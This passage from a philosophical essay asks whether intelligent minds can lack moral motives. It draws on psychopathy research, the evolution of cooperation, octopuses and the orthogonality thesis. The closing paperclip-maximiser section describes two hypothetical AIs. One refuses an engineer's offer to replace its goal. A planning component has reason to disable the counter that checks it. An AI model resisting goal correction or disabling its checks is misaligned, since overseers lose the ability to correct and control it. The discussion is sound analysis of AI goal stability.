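Marshall and colleagues consider the possibility that psychopathic people understand morality well enough but do not care about it. This sounds like the amoralist whom philosophers use to argue against motivational internalism. But psychopathic people may also understand morality differently. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study suggesting that people with high psychopathy scores differ both in their own standards and in their sense of what society accepts. In any case, a modest correlation across hundreds of people does not show that any one of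 them sincerely thinks cruelty is wrong and feels no reluctance at all to be cruel.

### Plans, punishments and regret

Cleckley's patients were poor at getting what they wanted. He described people who threw away jobs, marriages and money for trivial gains, and he listed failure to follow any life plan as a feature of psychopathy. These patients resemble Plato's tyrant, or Korsgaard's student who never gets round to studying, more than the consistent Caligula.

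Experiments have found milder versions of the same trouble. Joseph Newman and colleagues (1987) had prisoners play a card game in which 90% of the first ten cards won money, 80% of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten. If each card wins or loses $1, a player who stops after 40 or 50 cards is $20 ahead on average, and one who plays all 100 is $10 behind. Psychopathic prisoners played longer and lost more than other prisoners. When the game displayed their recent results and made them wait five seconds before the next card, they did about as well as the others. Newman proposed that psychopathic people find it hard to adjust once they have set out on a course of action. In *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) call this one of the most influential explanations of psychopathy, though the causes remain contested.

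Arielle Baskin-Sommers and Joshua Buckholtz (2016) studied regret in 62 men, some with high psychopathy scores. According to ScienceBlog's *Psychopaths can regret bad decisions*, the psychopathic men felt regret when they discovered that another choice would have paid better, but they didn't make choices that would have avoided that regret. Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017) quotes one of the researchers calling this "a blindness to future regret". Baskin-Sommers told Medical Xpress (2016) that such regret concerns only oneself and does not imply remorse for hurting others.

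These men ignore a feeling they are going to have, much as Parfit's Tuesday man ignores the pain he will feel next Tuesday. This suggests that the men's earlier and later selves also work against each other.

Psychopathy does not appear to be a general failure of reason. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which drew on 143 studies of psychopathy and two related traits, found no meaningful relationship between psychopathy and intelligence overall, though the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy had a small negative relationship with it. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* describes adults with psychopathic traits as having normal executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control what they do.

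Some researchers write about "successful" psychopaths, whose charm and lack of fear help their careers. Sanz-García and colleagues found an average psychopathy rate of 12.9% across three studies of people who worked for companies or belonged to professional organisations, but the studies covered only 668 people. One study used Hare's full checklist, and eight of its 203 managers scored 30 or more. Their colleagues thought them good at communication and strategy but poor at managing people. The other two studies relied on questionnaires. Some of these give points for boldness, which a kind and conscientious executive may also have.

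### What prisons do to the sample

Most of the evidence comes from prisoners, and people who plan badly are more likely to end up in prison. As a hypothetical example, suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, one in ten is callous, one in ten is impulsive, and the two traits are unrelated.

| | People in the town | Chance of prison | Number in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callous and impulsive | 100 | 30% | 30 |
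| Callous only | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Impulsive only | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

In the town, 10% of callous people are impulsive, but in the prison 30 of the 48 callous people are, or about 63%. A psychologist who met callous people only in the prison would conclude that the two traits go together, and would miss the 882 callous people who control themselves and remain free. Comparing callous prisoners with other prisoners helps, because it shows that 53% of the others are impulsive too, but the study would still leave out those 882 people.

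Prison life can also cause some of the differences. In The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025), Larsen points to head injuries, drug use and solitary confinement, which most brain-imaging studies do not properly account for.

### Is the fault in reason or in feeling?

Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalism, the view that morality comes from reason. They seem to reason about as well as other people, yet Blair's experiment suggested that they had a poor grasp of moral wrongs. They differed from other people in their weak emotional response to suffering, so Nichols concluded that the capacity for moral judgement depends on emotion.

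This argument works only if psychopaths' moral judgement is defective, and the later evidence for that is thin. If their judgement is nearly normal, they are weaker evidence against rationalism about moral judgement but stronger evidence against motivational internalism, because they would know what is wrong and care little about it.

Heidi Maibom (2005) challenged Nichols's other premise. She argued that psychopaths have narrow attention and fail to fit their means to their ends, so they also reason badly about what to do. If so, a rationalist can still blame their immorality on faulty reasoning. Jeanette Kennett (2006) replied similarly that psychopaths hardly treat anything as a reason that binds them from one day to the next, and that people who take so little account of their own future are unlikely to take account of anyone else's. She had earlier compared psychopaths with autistic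 people, many of whom are very conscientious although they find it hard to tell what others feel. She concluded that moral concern can come from respect for reasons. But autism mainly affects cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what others feel. Critics reply that other people's pain often distresses autistic people once they know about it, so their conscientiousness may owe as much to feeling as to reason.

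The best way to settle this would be to study people who are callous but plan well. Maibom and Kennett should expect few such people, while Nichols could expect many. Researchers have not found and tested enough of them to decide between these views. The known faults in reasoning also look too small to explain the lack of moral concern that rationalists attribute to them. A five-second pause corrected much of the prisoners' poor card-playing, but would be very unlikely to make them kind.

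Even if Maibom and Kennett are right about every living psychopath, their claims are only about human beings. Planning and concern for others might fail together in people because human brains use some of the same mechanisms for both, and a mind built differently could have one without the other.

### Disorder or strategy

On a common definition, a condition is a mental disorder only if something in the mind has failed to do what it evolved to do. Some researchers think psychopathy involves no such failure. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that it is partly an evolved strategy of cheating, which works while cheats are rare because most people are trusting and easy to exploit. As cheats multiply, people grow wary and cheating works less well, so the number of cheats settles at a low level.

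In 2012, Daniel Krupp and colleagues tested whether psychopathy is an evolved strategy for cheating others or a disorder. If it evolved, natural selection should have favoured cheats who spared their own relatives, whereas a disorder might put relatives at greater risk. Among 289 violent offenders, those with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to have attacked their kin. This fits the evolutionary account, but psychopathic offenders may also commit more robberies, which mostly target strangers, and fewer crimes of family anger, which would produce the same pattern.

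Larsen's null results for brain structure weaken the case that psychopathy is a disorder, but they give little support to the view that it is an inherited strategy, because such a strategy would also have to affect the brain. An evolved strategy would not make a person's goals coherent either. People who cheated impulsively might have left many descendants even if cheating brought them only trouble.

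Other people can also punish cheating. Psychotherapy Networker's *Sympathy For The Devil* recounts a report by the Harvard researcher Jane Murphy about Inuit people near the Bering Strait, who had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, cheats and steals and ignores reprimands. When Murphy asked what would happen to such a man, someone told her he would have been pushed off the ice when nobody was looking.

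### Treatment at Mendota

Courts and prisons have sometimes used Hare's checklist as if it could identify people who are beyond hope, which Augustine thought nobody could do. According to The Marshall Project, officials kept high scorers in prison longer and withheld therapy because they thought it was a waste of time. This belief was based in large part on a 1992 study, which found that psychopathic patients from a Canadian institution committed new crimes sooner and more violently than a comparison group. It later emerged that the institution had stripped patients naked, shut them in a closet for days and given them hallucinogens.

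The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin has had better results. The state set it up in 1995 for boys whom ordinary juvenile prisons could not manage. Its staff assume that punishing a defiant boy makes him more defiant, which leads to more punishment. To try to break this cycle, they respond to misbehaviour with more therapy as well as tighter security. *Treatment response of adolescent offenders with psychopathy features* (Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues, 2006) compared 56 boys who received the full treatment with 85 who went through the ordinary system. All had high scores on the youth version of the checklist. Over the next two years, the boys in the ordinary system were more than twice as likely to commit another violent offence.

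CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates such programmes, notes that treatment made no significant difference to reoffending in general. Staff chose who received it instead of assigning it at random, although the researchers corrected for this statistically. In March 2026 a review of eight studies, *Effects of the Decompression Treatment Model on Delinquent Behavior in Youth*, concluded that boys who took full part in the programme showed a moderate, lasting fall in both violent and non-violent offending. Non-invasive brain stimulation, a more direct approach, has made less progress. *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation* (Camara, Sergiou and colleagues, 2026) found only one study that had tried it on psychopathic people, and the stimulation had no effect.

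The boys at Mendota may have committed fewer assaults because they had come to care about other people or because they had learned that assaults got them into trouble, and we can't tell which from court records. Zhukeepa might still see their improvement as support for the mistake theory, because it came when the staff stopped treating them purely as enemies. Adolescents are still developing, so the boys' progress is weak evidence about adults whose characters are settled. It is good evidence against giving up on people because of a test score, which matters to a religion or a prison service whatever caused the change.

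### Larsen's attack on the diagnosis

Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, argues that courts should stop using the diagnosis. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, recent studies dispute the checklist manual's claims that psychopathic people are extraordinarily dangerous, benefit little from treatment and have impaired moral capacities. Larsen goes further in a later essay, "There Are No Psychopaths", where he says that virtually every claim about psychopathy has either been refuted or failed to find support in experiments (discussed in The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, 2026).

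The forensic psychologist Henry Richards told The Marshall Project that Larsen leaves out a lot of nuance and that many researchers already believe psychopathy is treatable. Richards also thinks Larsen has no convincing alternative explanation for why a small number of people commit so many crimes. The Conversation's *Psychopathy* (2026) takes the middle view that the traits plainly exist but do not appear in daily life the way people expect.

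Some new evidence supports that last point. *Practical Contributions of Psychopathy Research* comments on a 2026 study by Vize and colleagues, who asked two groups of people to report their feelings and behaviour during their daily lives. Psychopathic traits explained very little of either. This also bears on Zhukeepa's remark that sociopaths tend to be miserable. If people with more of these traits were usually unhappy, their reports should have shown it. The reader who imagined a contented sociopath may therefore have been right. The study may not apply to prisoners or to people with the most extreme scores.

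### What psychopathy can settle

This evidence bears most directly on one of the five meanings of "anti-natural", the claim that such a mind is hard to produce. Human development seldom produces even the imperfect version identified by Hare's checklist, and many of the people who fit it seem to retain some capacity for empathy or regret. If Larsen is right that there are no psychopaths, the claim is stronger for human beings, because upbringing and evolution would then have produced no clear case.

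The evidence that people with psychopathy fare badly is more mixed. They are heavily over-represented in prisons, and by one Yupik account someone would have pushed a *kunlangeta* off the ice. But a few do well in business, and psychologists may never study the most successful. Many of the failures could also be due to recklessness rather than callousness.

It is still unknown whether such a mind is unstable, because nobody has given a psychopathic person full information and the power to redesign their own motives, and observed what they chose. Experiments also cannot show that cruelty is an error about value. A prisoner who keeps turning over losing cards in an experiment is making a mistake by his own standards, but if he robbed a stranger competently and felt fine afterwards, no scan or questionnaire could show that he had made a mistake about what is valuable.

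Psychologists have not found a convincing example of a person with coherent goals and no moral motives. Such a person would probably score low on their standard test for psychopathy.

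## Hive bees, octopuses and imagined aliens

People with psychopathy belong to a species whose ancestors lived in groups for millions of years. To find out whether evolution could produce an intelligent mind with no drive to cooperate, we have to look at animals with a different past, or imagine some. Charles Darwin did both in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human being, for these reasons:

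1. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy and do favours, though only for members of its own group.
2. An intelligent animal keeps remembering what it has done. Hunger is strong but brief, and hard to recall after a meal, whereas the social instinct is always there. An animal that took a companion's food will look back and feel bad about it.
3. Once the animals can talk, they tell one another how to behave, and sympathy makes each of them care what the others think.
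4. Habit strengthens both the instinct and the obedience.

Darwin didn't expect every such conscience to resemble ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder solution. Darwin replied that many human societies had kept their numbers down by killing baby girls. Sidgwick's hope is close to Zhukeepa's, that a cleverer mind would be kinder. Darwin's reply shows that cleverness has not always made people kinder, but it leaves open what longer reflection would do to a bee. His argument also starts from an animal with social instincts, so it doesn't apply to one without them.

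In 1985 the philosopher Michael Ruse asked a similar question in the title of an essay, "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" On his view, the answer depends on how the Andromedans evolved. He calls morality "an invention of the genes rather than of humans" in Sommers's *An Interview with Michael Ruse*. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson object to treating ethical premises as eternal truths independent of human evolution. They imagine intelligent aliens who consider cannibalism and the killing of parents highly moral.

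Ruse argues in *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics* that Darwinism points to "an essential relativism about morality", and that this strikes at the core of Christian thinking about how to behave. But relativism doesn't follow from the bee example alone. Evolution also gave us our ability to count, and a species that evolved to count badly would be wrong. A moral realist can say that the dutiful bees are wrong in the same way, but then has to explain why evolution would have brought us any closer to the moral truth than it brought them.

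The child-eating aliens that Carlsmith discusses are the Babyeaters from Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). Each parent has far more children than the tribe can feed and eats nearly all of them, although the children can think and do not want to die. The Babyeaters regard a parent who spares its own children as a cheat, because that parent leaves the sacrifice to its neighbours.

| Situation | Babyeater | Mind with no moral psychology |
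|---|---|---|
| It secretly spares one of its children | Feels guilty | Feels nothing, and checks that nobody saw |
| It discovers that a neighbour has spared one | Is indignant | Wonders whether to blackmail the neighbour |
| It has promised to share food and could get away with keeping it | Usually shares | Keeps it |

The Babyeaters have guilt, fairness and loyalty, but attach them to acts that horrify us. They and the bees show how different another species' morality might be, but neither is an example of a mind without morality. If anything, the story fits the view that intelligent species will have cooperative drives, because Yudkowsky attributes the aliens' conscience to their need for one another.

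### Why a bee might kill her brother

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. Let c be what the help costs the helper, b what the relative gains, both counted in offspring, and r their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through recent common descent. A gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

Suppose a ground squirrel that gives an alarm call attracts the predator's attention and so loses 0.1 offspring on average, while each sister within earshot gains 0.15. Full sisters have a relatedness of 1/2. With one sister nearby, the gain weighted by relatedness is 1/2 × 0.15 = 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so selection favours silence. With two sisters it is 0.15, and selection favours calling. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so with the same gain each, it would take six of them for selection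 to favour calling.

The rule can also favour killing. In autumn, worker bees drive the drones, their brothers, out of the hive to die. A worker has a relatedness of 1/4 to a brother. Her relatedness to a sister is 3/4 if they have the same father and 1/4 if they don't, which averages 0.3 if the queen has mated equally with ten drones. Suppose a drone would leave 0.1 more offspring if he stayed, but the honey he ate would have let the worker's sisters leave 0.2 more. Weighted by the worker's relatedness to each, the drone's gain is 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.025 and the sisters' loss is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so selection favours throwing him out.

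Hamilton's rule explains why social animals so often help their kin, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. A squirrel may give an alarm call out of something like affection, and a bee may act by reflex. The rule predicts no costly help for strangers, whose relatedness is about zero, unless they are likely to return the favour. Selection has little opportunity to favour kindness in an animal that hardly ever meets its relatives.

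### Extortion and its limits

Strangers can still gain by trading favours, as Kant's devils did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The New Atlantis (2017) describes altruism and cooperation as critical to success in nature. But William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that one player can force another to accept an unfair share.

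Take the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. One of Press and Dyson's extortioners looks only at the last round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
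| Both defected | 0 |

These odd numbers come from a single formula. Let X be the extortioner's payoff in the last round and Y the partner's. Count the extortioner's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, and to get its new chance of cooperating, add

[(X − 1) − 3(Y − 1)] / 26

After mutual cooperation this is (2 − 6)/26, so the chance falls from 1 to 22/26, or 11/13. A probability can't keep rising or falling for ever, so over many rounds these changes must average out at zero. That is possible only if, on average,

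X − 1 = 3(Y − 1)

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a proof along these lines in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. Whatever its partner does, the extortioner gains three times as much over the mutual-defection payoff as the partner. If the partner always defects, they both get 1. If the partner always cooperates, the partner gets 1.91 and the extortioner gets 3.73, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. A partner that only tries to raise its own score will therefore give in and cooperate. Only a partner that understands what the extortioner is doing can sensibly hold out for better terms.

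If this strategy succeeds, others will copy or inherit it, and extortioners will start to meet each other. It may therefore be less ideal for a mind without scruples than it looks.

| | Against an extortioner | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner gets | 1 | 3.73 |
| Unconditional cooperator gets | 1.91 | 3 |

Extortioners do better than cooperators when rare and worse when common. The two types balance at four extortioners to every five cooperators, much as Mealey expected the proportion of psychopathic cheats to level off.

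Hilbe and colleagues found that more discriminating strategies can invade mixtures like this. The most successful was win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. When they let any strategy with a one-round memory arise, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where a player can gain an advantage by lowering its rivals' payoffs. In larger populations, extortioners helped break up groups of pure defectors, and cooperative strategies then replaced the extortioners. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014) reports a similar effect in spatial games and compares extortion to a Trojan horse for cooperators.

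Extortion lasts longer when extortioners don't have to deal with their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues modelled a host species and the microbes inside it. When the microbes evolved faster than the hosts, they did well at first because they adapted quickly to each host. In the long run, though, the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. A ruthless species might therefore prosper by exploiting another, even if ruthlessness among its own members would ruin it.

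People give in to extortion too. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), volunteers played against computer programs. When the games were long enough and the volunteers knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs scored higher than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs scored higher than they would have through mutual cooperation.

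The simulations support one version of the claim that ruthless minds lose, since extortion does badly in a large population whose members all deal with one another. But any program can follow the win-stay, lose-shift rule, rewarding and punishing others without caring about them, so the rule's success is no evidence that evolution favours intrinsic concern.

### The octopus

Octopuses are the standard example of intelligence with little social life. They open jars to get food, and some carry coconut shells to hide in. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, in *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019), say an octopus's nervous system has up to 500 million cells, but they warn that simple mechanisms may explain some of this flexible behaviour. Most octopuses live alone, and cannibalism is widespread among their relatives. Octopuses rarely live longer than two years, and many die after breeding once.

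Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues trace octopuses' combination of intelligence and short lives to their ancestors' loss, about 275 million years ago, of the shell inherited from snail-like molluscs. Without it, they could live and hunt in many new places but were much easier to eat. Selection favoured animals that could outwit predators and find hidden prey. It also favoured early breeding, because few animals would survive for long. The nautilus, which kept its shell, lives for up to 20 years. Some sea slugs also lost their shells but did not become clever, perhaps because their brains were too small to build on.

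*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compares 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live on or near the seabed, where food is richer and more varied, tended to have larger brains than those of open water. This relationship was about two-thirds as strong as the one between brain size and body size. Social species may have had slightly smaller brains, but the margin of error included no difference. These findings are only correlations, and the main measure of social life just divided species into solitary and gregarious. The pattern can differ among vertebrates. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares wild cichlids within a species and finds support for the view that social life goes with larger brains.

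Octopuses may still have some social drives. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave four of them MDMA (ecstasy), which tends to make people feel close to one another. Each octopus could move between three chambers, one containing an object and another a male octopus in a perforated container. After taking the drug, the animals spent more time near the other octopus. Edsinger and Dölen concluded that MDMA makes octopuses more sociable, as it does humans, even though the two lineages separated more than 500 million years ago.

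Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior*, point out that the experiment had no placebo group. Three of the four octopuses had already met the same male in an earlier test, so they may have grown bolder because they had learned that he couldn't get out. Edsinger and Dölen had also used these three animals' earlier results as their baseline for the drug test, without saying so in print. If a better experiment confirmed the effect, octopuses might resemble the offenders whose brains Keysers scanned, with a capacity for sociability that is usually inactive.

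Octopuses also hunt with fish. For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024), Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues spent about 120 hours diving in the Red Sea, filmed 13 hunts and reconstructed each animal's path in three dimensions. Goatfish scouted ahead and influenced where the group went, while the octopus decided whether and when the group moved. The octopus also punched fish, mainly blacktip groupers, which usually wait for others to find the prey. It punched less when blue goatfish, the most active scouts, were present.

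An octopus catches hidden prey by spreading the web between its arms over a rock or coral. Researchers watching this couldn't see what the octopus ate, but in a separate experiment octopuses kept their webs over objects longer when there was food inside.

| Octopus hunting | Times it spread its web in 100 seconds | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 4.6 seconds |
| With blacktip groupers | 4.7 | 7.4 seconds |
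| With blue goatfish | 2.4 | 13.8 seconds |

The octopus made far fewer attempts with blue goatfish than when it hunted alone, and it probably succeeded more often. Its figures with blacktips were not reliably different from its figures alone, so those fish brought it little or no benefit.

This is a fairly clear case of instrumental cooperation. An octopus that punches a freeloader can seem to have a sense of fairness, but an octopus that cared only about crabs would have the same reason to punch. The hunts also complicate the idea that octopuses became clever without social interaction, because an animal that avoids its own species may still need to keep track of several partners from other species.

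### Knowledge that outlives its owner

Octopuses don't build telescopes, and there may be a reason why no solitary animal ever would. An octopus has to work out nearly everything for itself, and its knowledge dies with it. Suppose that each generation discovers 10 useful things and passes on a fraction f of all that it knows. Knowledge then levels off at

10 / (1 − f)

If each animal discovers 10 things in its lifetime, an ordinary member of the species eventually knows 10 things if nothing gets passed on, 20 if half of what each generation knows does, 100 at 90% and 1,000 at 99%. Even a much cleverer solitary animal that discovered 50 things would know less than an ordinary member of a species that passed on 90%.

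Michael Muthukrishna, who worked on the 2026 cephalopod study, had earlier built a more elaborate model with other colleagues. It assumes that large brains put an animal at a disadvantage in themselves but can hold more knowledge, which helps it survive or breed. As Basava and colleagues describe it, most conditions in the simulations produced animals that learn mainly by themselves, and these could still evolve large brains if their surroundings were rich enough. A small range of conditions produced animals that learn mainly from others. In an even narrower range, knowledge and brain size kept increasing together, as they seem to have done in humans. This required accurate copying and a variety of individuals to copy from.

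The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the explorers Burke and Wills to illustrate how much people depend on learning from others. The two men died in the Australian interior in 1861, after living on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. They were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but had not learned enough from them.

This makes it likely that a species with human-level intelligence would be social, but not necessarily kind. An animal can learn by watching its neighbours without caring about them, much as octopuses search places where fish have just struck. A long childhood is harder without concern for others, because adults have to feed the young for years without harming them. Parental love may be enough, though, and devoted parents can be merciless to everyone else. The argument also concerns how a species becomes intelligent, not what each member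 must be like afterwards, so a ruthless person can still learn from libraries once they exist.

### Sixty societies and one species

Humans seem to agree about the value of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements of such behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could win admiration because it showed that a man was not afraid of them.

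Because the researchers looked only for these seven kinds of behaviour, the study can't show that morality consists only of cooperation. It does suggest that many human societies are unlikely to despise any of the seven. But public praise is weak evidence of private motives, since each of Kant's devils would praise honesty in his neighbours. The norms can also apply only within the group, as they did among Bartholomew Roberts's pirates.

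All 60 societies belong to one species, so they count as a single case of what evolution produces. This case shows that cooperative drives are compatible with human-level intelligence and that at least one social route leads to such intelligence. It is poor evidence about how many other routes exist. Under one theory, every highly intelligent species has cooperative drives, and under another, only half do. Finding one species that has them only doubles the odds of the first theory relative to the second.

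Even that may be too generous, because our species is not a random sample of intelligent species. Solitary creatures would be unlikely to debate whether intelligence requires cooperation, so nearly any species that does will be social, no matter how many intelligent solitary species exist elsewhere.

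## The paperclip maximiser

An engineered mind can lack the evolutionary history and childhood that help explain why social animals care about one another. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) expects even a very strange alien to have some familiar motives, such as avoiding injury or protecting its young, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about these things for their own sake. Its only aim might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

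The paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom first described in 2003, has become the standard example of a mind with coherent goals and no human moral psychology. Unlike Caligula, it wishes nobody any harm. It would dismantle a city for its iron, but only if that produced more paperclips than leaving the city alone.

### Weak and strong forms

In his paper, Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

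Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of the thesis. In the weak form, at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips effectively. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because the only difficulty it faces is that of making paperclips. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

His argument for the strong form begins with a visitor from space:

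1. An alien credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make.
2. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would still remember to eat, because starving people make no paperclips.
3. The thinking involved consists of factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan would produce.
4. The answers do not depend on why anyone is asking. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore plan at least as well as we could for the money.

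A critic who rejects the last step has to find a mental handicap that comes from wanting paperclips but not from being paid to make them. Perhaps the agent could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this failure would impair the rest of its thinking. Yudkowsky accepts that such a handicap would refute the strong form.

### One planner, two goals

Suppose a computer runs a steelworks in a town with a hospital. Its program contains a table of five plans. It multiplies the value of each plan's result by the chance that the plan will work, then carries out the plan with the highest score. If a plan fails, the steelworks produces nothing and the hospital carries on as before.

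| Plan | Chance of working | Extra paperclips | Extra patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips now | 100% | 20,000 | 0 |
| Make hospital beds now | 100% | 0 | 200 |
| Repair the furnace, then make paperclips | 80% | 50,000 | 0 |
| Repair the furnace, then make beds | 80% | 0 | 500 |
| Repair the furnace, then melt down the hospital's beds for paperclips | 80% | 60,000 | −300 |

If "value" means the number of paperclips, the five plans score 20,000, 0, 40,000, 0 and 48,000, and the computer melts down the beds. If an engineer changes one line of the program so that "value" means the number of patients, the scores become 0, 200, 0, 400 and −240, and the computer repairs the furnace and makes beds.

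Both versions use the same facts and search them in the same way. Both repair the furnace, since more steel helps with either goal. The paperclip version has the figure for the 300 patients in its table but never uses it in its calculation.

The example shows that a planner can have a ruthless goal and still plan just as well. It does not show how often anyone would build such a planner. If a hundred companies tried to build the hospital version, the paperclip version would be equally possible whether ninety-nine of them succeeded or only one. Bostrom does not claim that a new AI's goals will be like a random draw from all possible goals, though many people conclude this because they take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also reads the orthogonality thesis modestly, as meaning that great intelligence does not guarantee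 any particular final goal, so we should not be extremely confident in advance that a new agent will be harmless.

Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with the goal of making paperclips than one with human values. That is a prediction about engineering, and it could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

### Ways to build one

The steelworks planner is simple, and its designer filled in the table. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *General purpose intelligence* that highly intelligent machines could have strange goals too. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which nobody could run. An agent with such resources that wanted paperclips could try to design an ordinary machine that would pursue them efficiently. If no such machine could exist, the agent would fail, and so would a human society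 with a million years to work on the problem and every reason to solve it. Armstrong finds it extraordinarily hard to believe that both would fail.

Armstrong also suggests practical ways to build such a mind. A person with a gun to their head may put great ingenuity into almost any task, so an engineer could write a program in which one part plans and a much simpler part counts paperclips and punishes the planner if there are too few. The weakness of this design is that the planner really wants to avoid punishment, so it would have a reason to disable the counter. Armstrong expects that a planner anything like a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

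A better route uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a machine of ordinary human ability that wants paperclips. The machine would ask the oracle how many paperclips each plan would produce and carry out the plan that would produce the most, as the steelworks computer does, with the oracle filling in the table. A critic could reply that any oracle clever enough to answer would also be morally good enough to refuse, but would then have to explain why nobody could build one that simply answered.

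Armstrong thinks these arguments matter most while we know little about how people will build advanced AI. As we learn more, some goals will look much more likely than others, even if all remain possible.

### Gandhi and the pill

Even if someone built a paperclip maximiser, it might think about its goal and give it up. The main argument that it would not comes from an example of Yudkowsky's. Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered, is offered a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead him to commit murders, and he judges that future by the values he has now. A paperclip maximiser would similarly refuse to become kind, because a kind machine would make fewer paperclips.

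If the engineer offers to replace the steelworks computer's goal with the hospital goal, the computer can treat the offer as a sixth plan. Accepting would produce no extra paperclips, while keeping its goal has an expected yield of 48,000, so it declines. The hospital version would refuse the opposite change, since the same reasoning leads a computer to keep a good goal as well as a bad one.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might lose valuable deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of a bargain. It could have a reason to rewrite itself so that it wanted to keep its promises for their own sake, and to let its partners check that it had done so. Gauthier's constrained maximiser also keeps its promises when it could profit by breaking them, but this agent would have given itself a new final goal. It would have started with purely instrumental cooperation and acquired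 something much closer to a conscience. Its partners would probably need to be powerful enough to make the change worthwhile.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a cruder exception. A stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt a new goal, the preservation of ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 100,000,000,000,000,000 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and changes its goal. (Some decision theories would tell it to resist blackmail of this kind.)

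In both exceptions, the agent changes its goal because its old goal recommends the change. The maximiser is a better example of reflective stability than Voldemort or Aquinas's devil, because it can rewrite itself completely and compare its goal with any other, yet it always judges a goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view and see that ecosystems mattered more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind.

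Mathematical models give the assumption some support. According to Yudkowsky, by early 2017 researchers had described agents that could be given any utility function and would keep their goals while reasoning about themselves. The computing time they needed was roughly doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 18 billion billion when n = 6. These models show that an agent can reflect on itself without losing its goals, but they don't show that a practical machine would work the same way. Yudkowsky also reports Paul Christiano's worry that only some goals may be able to survive reflection in powerful AI systems, and that kind ones may not be among them.

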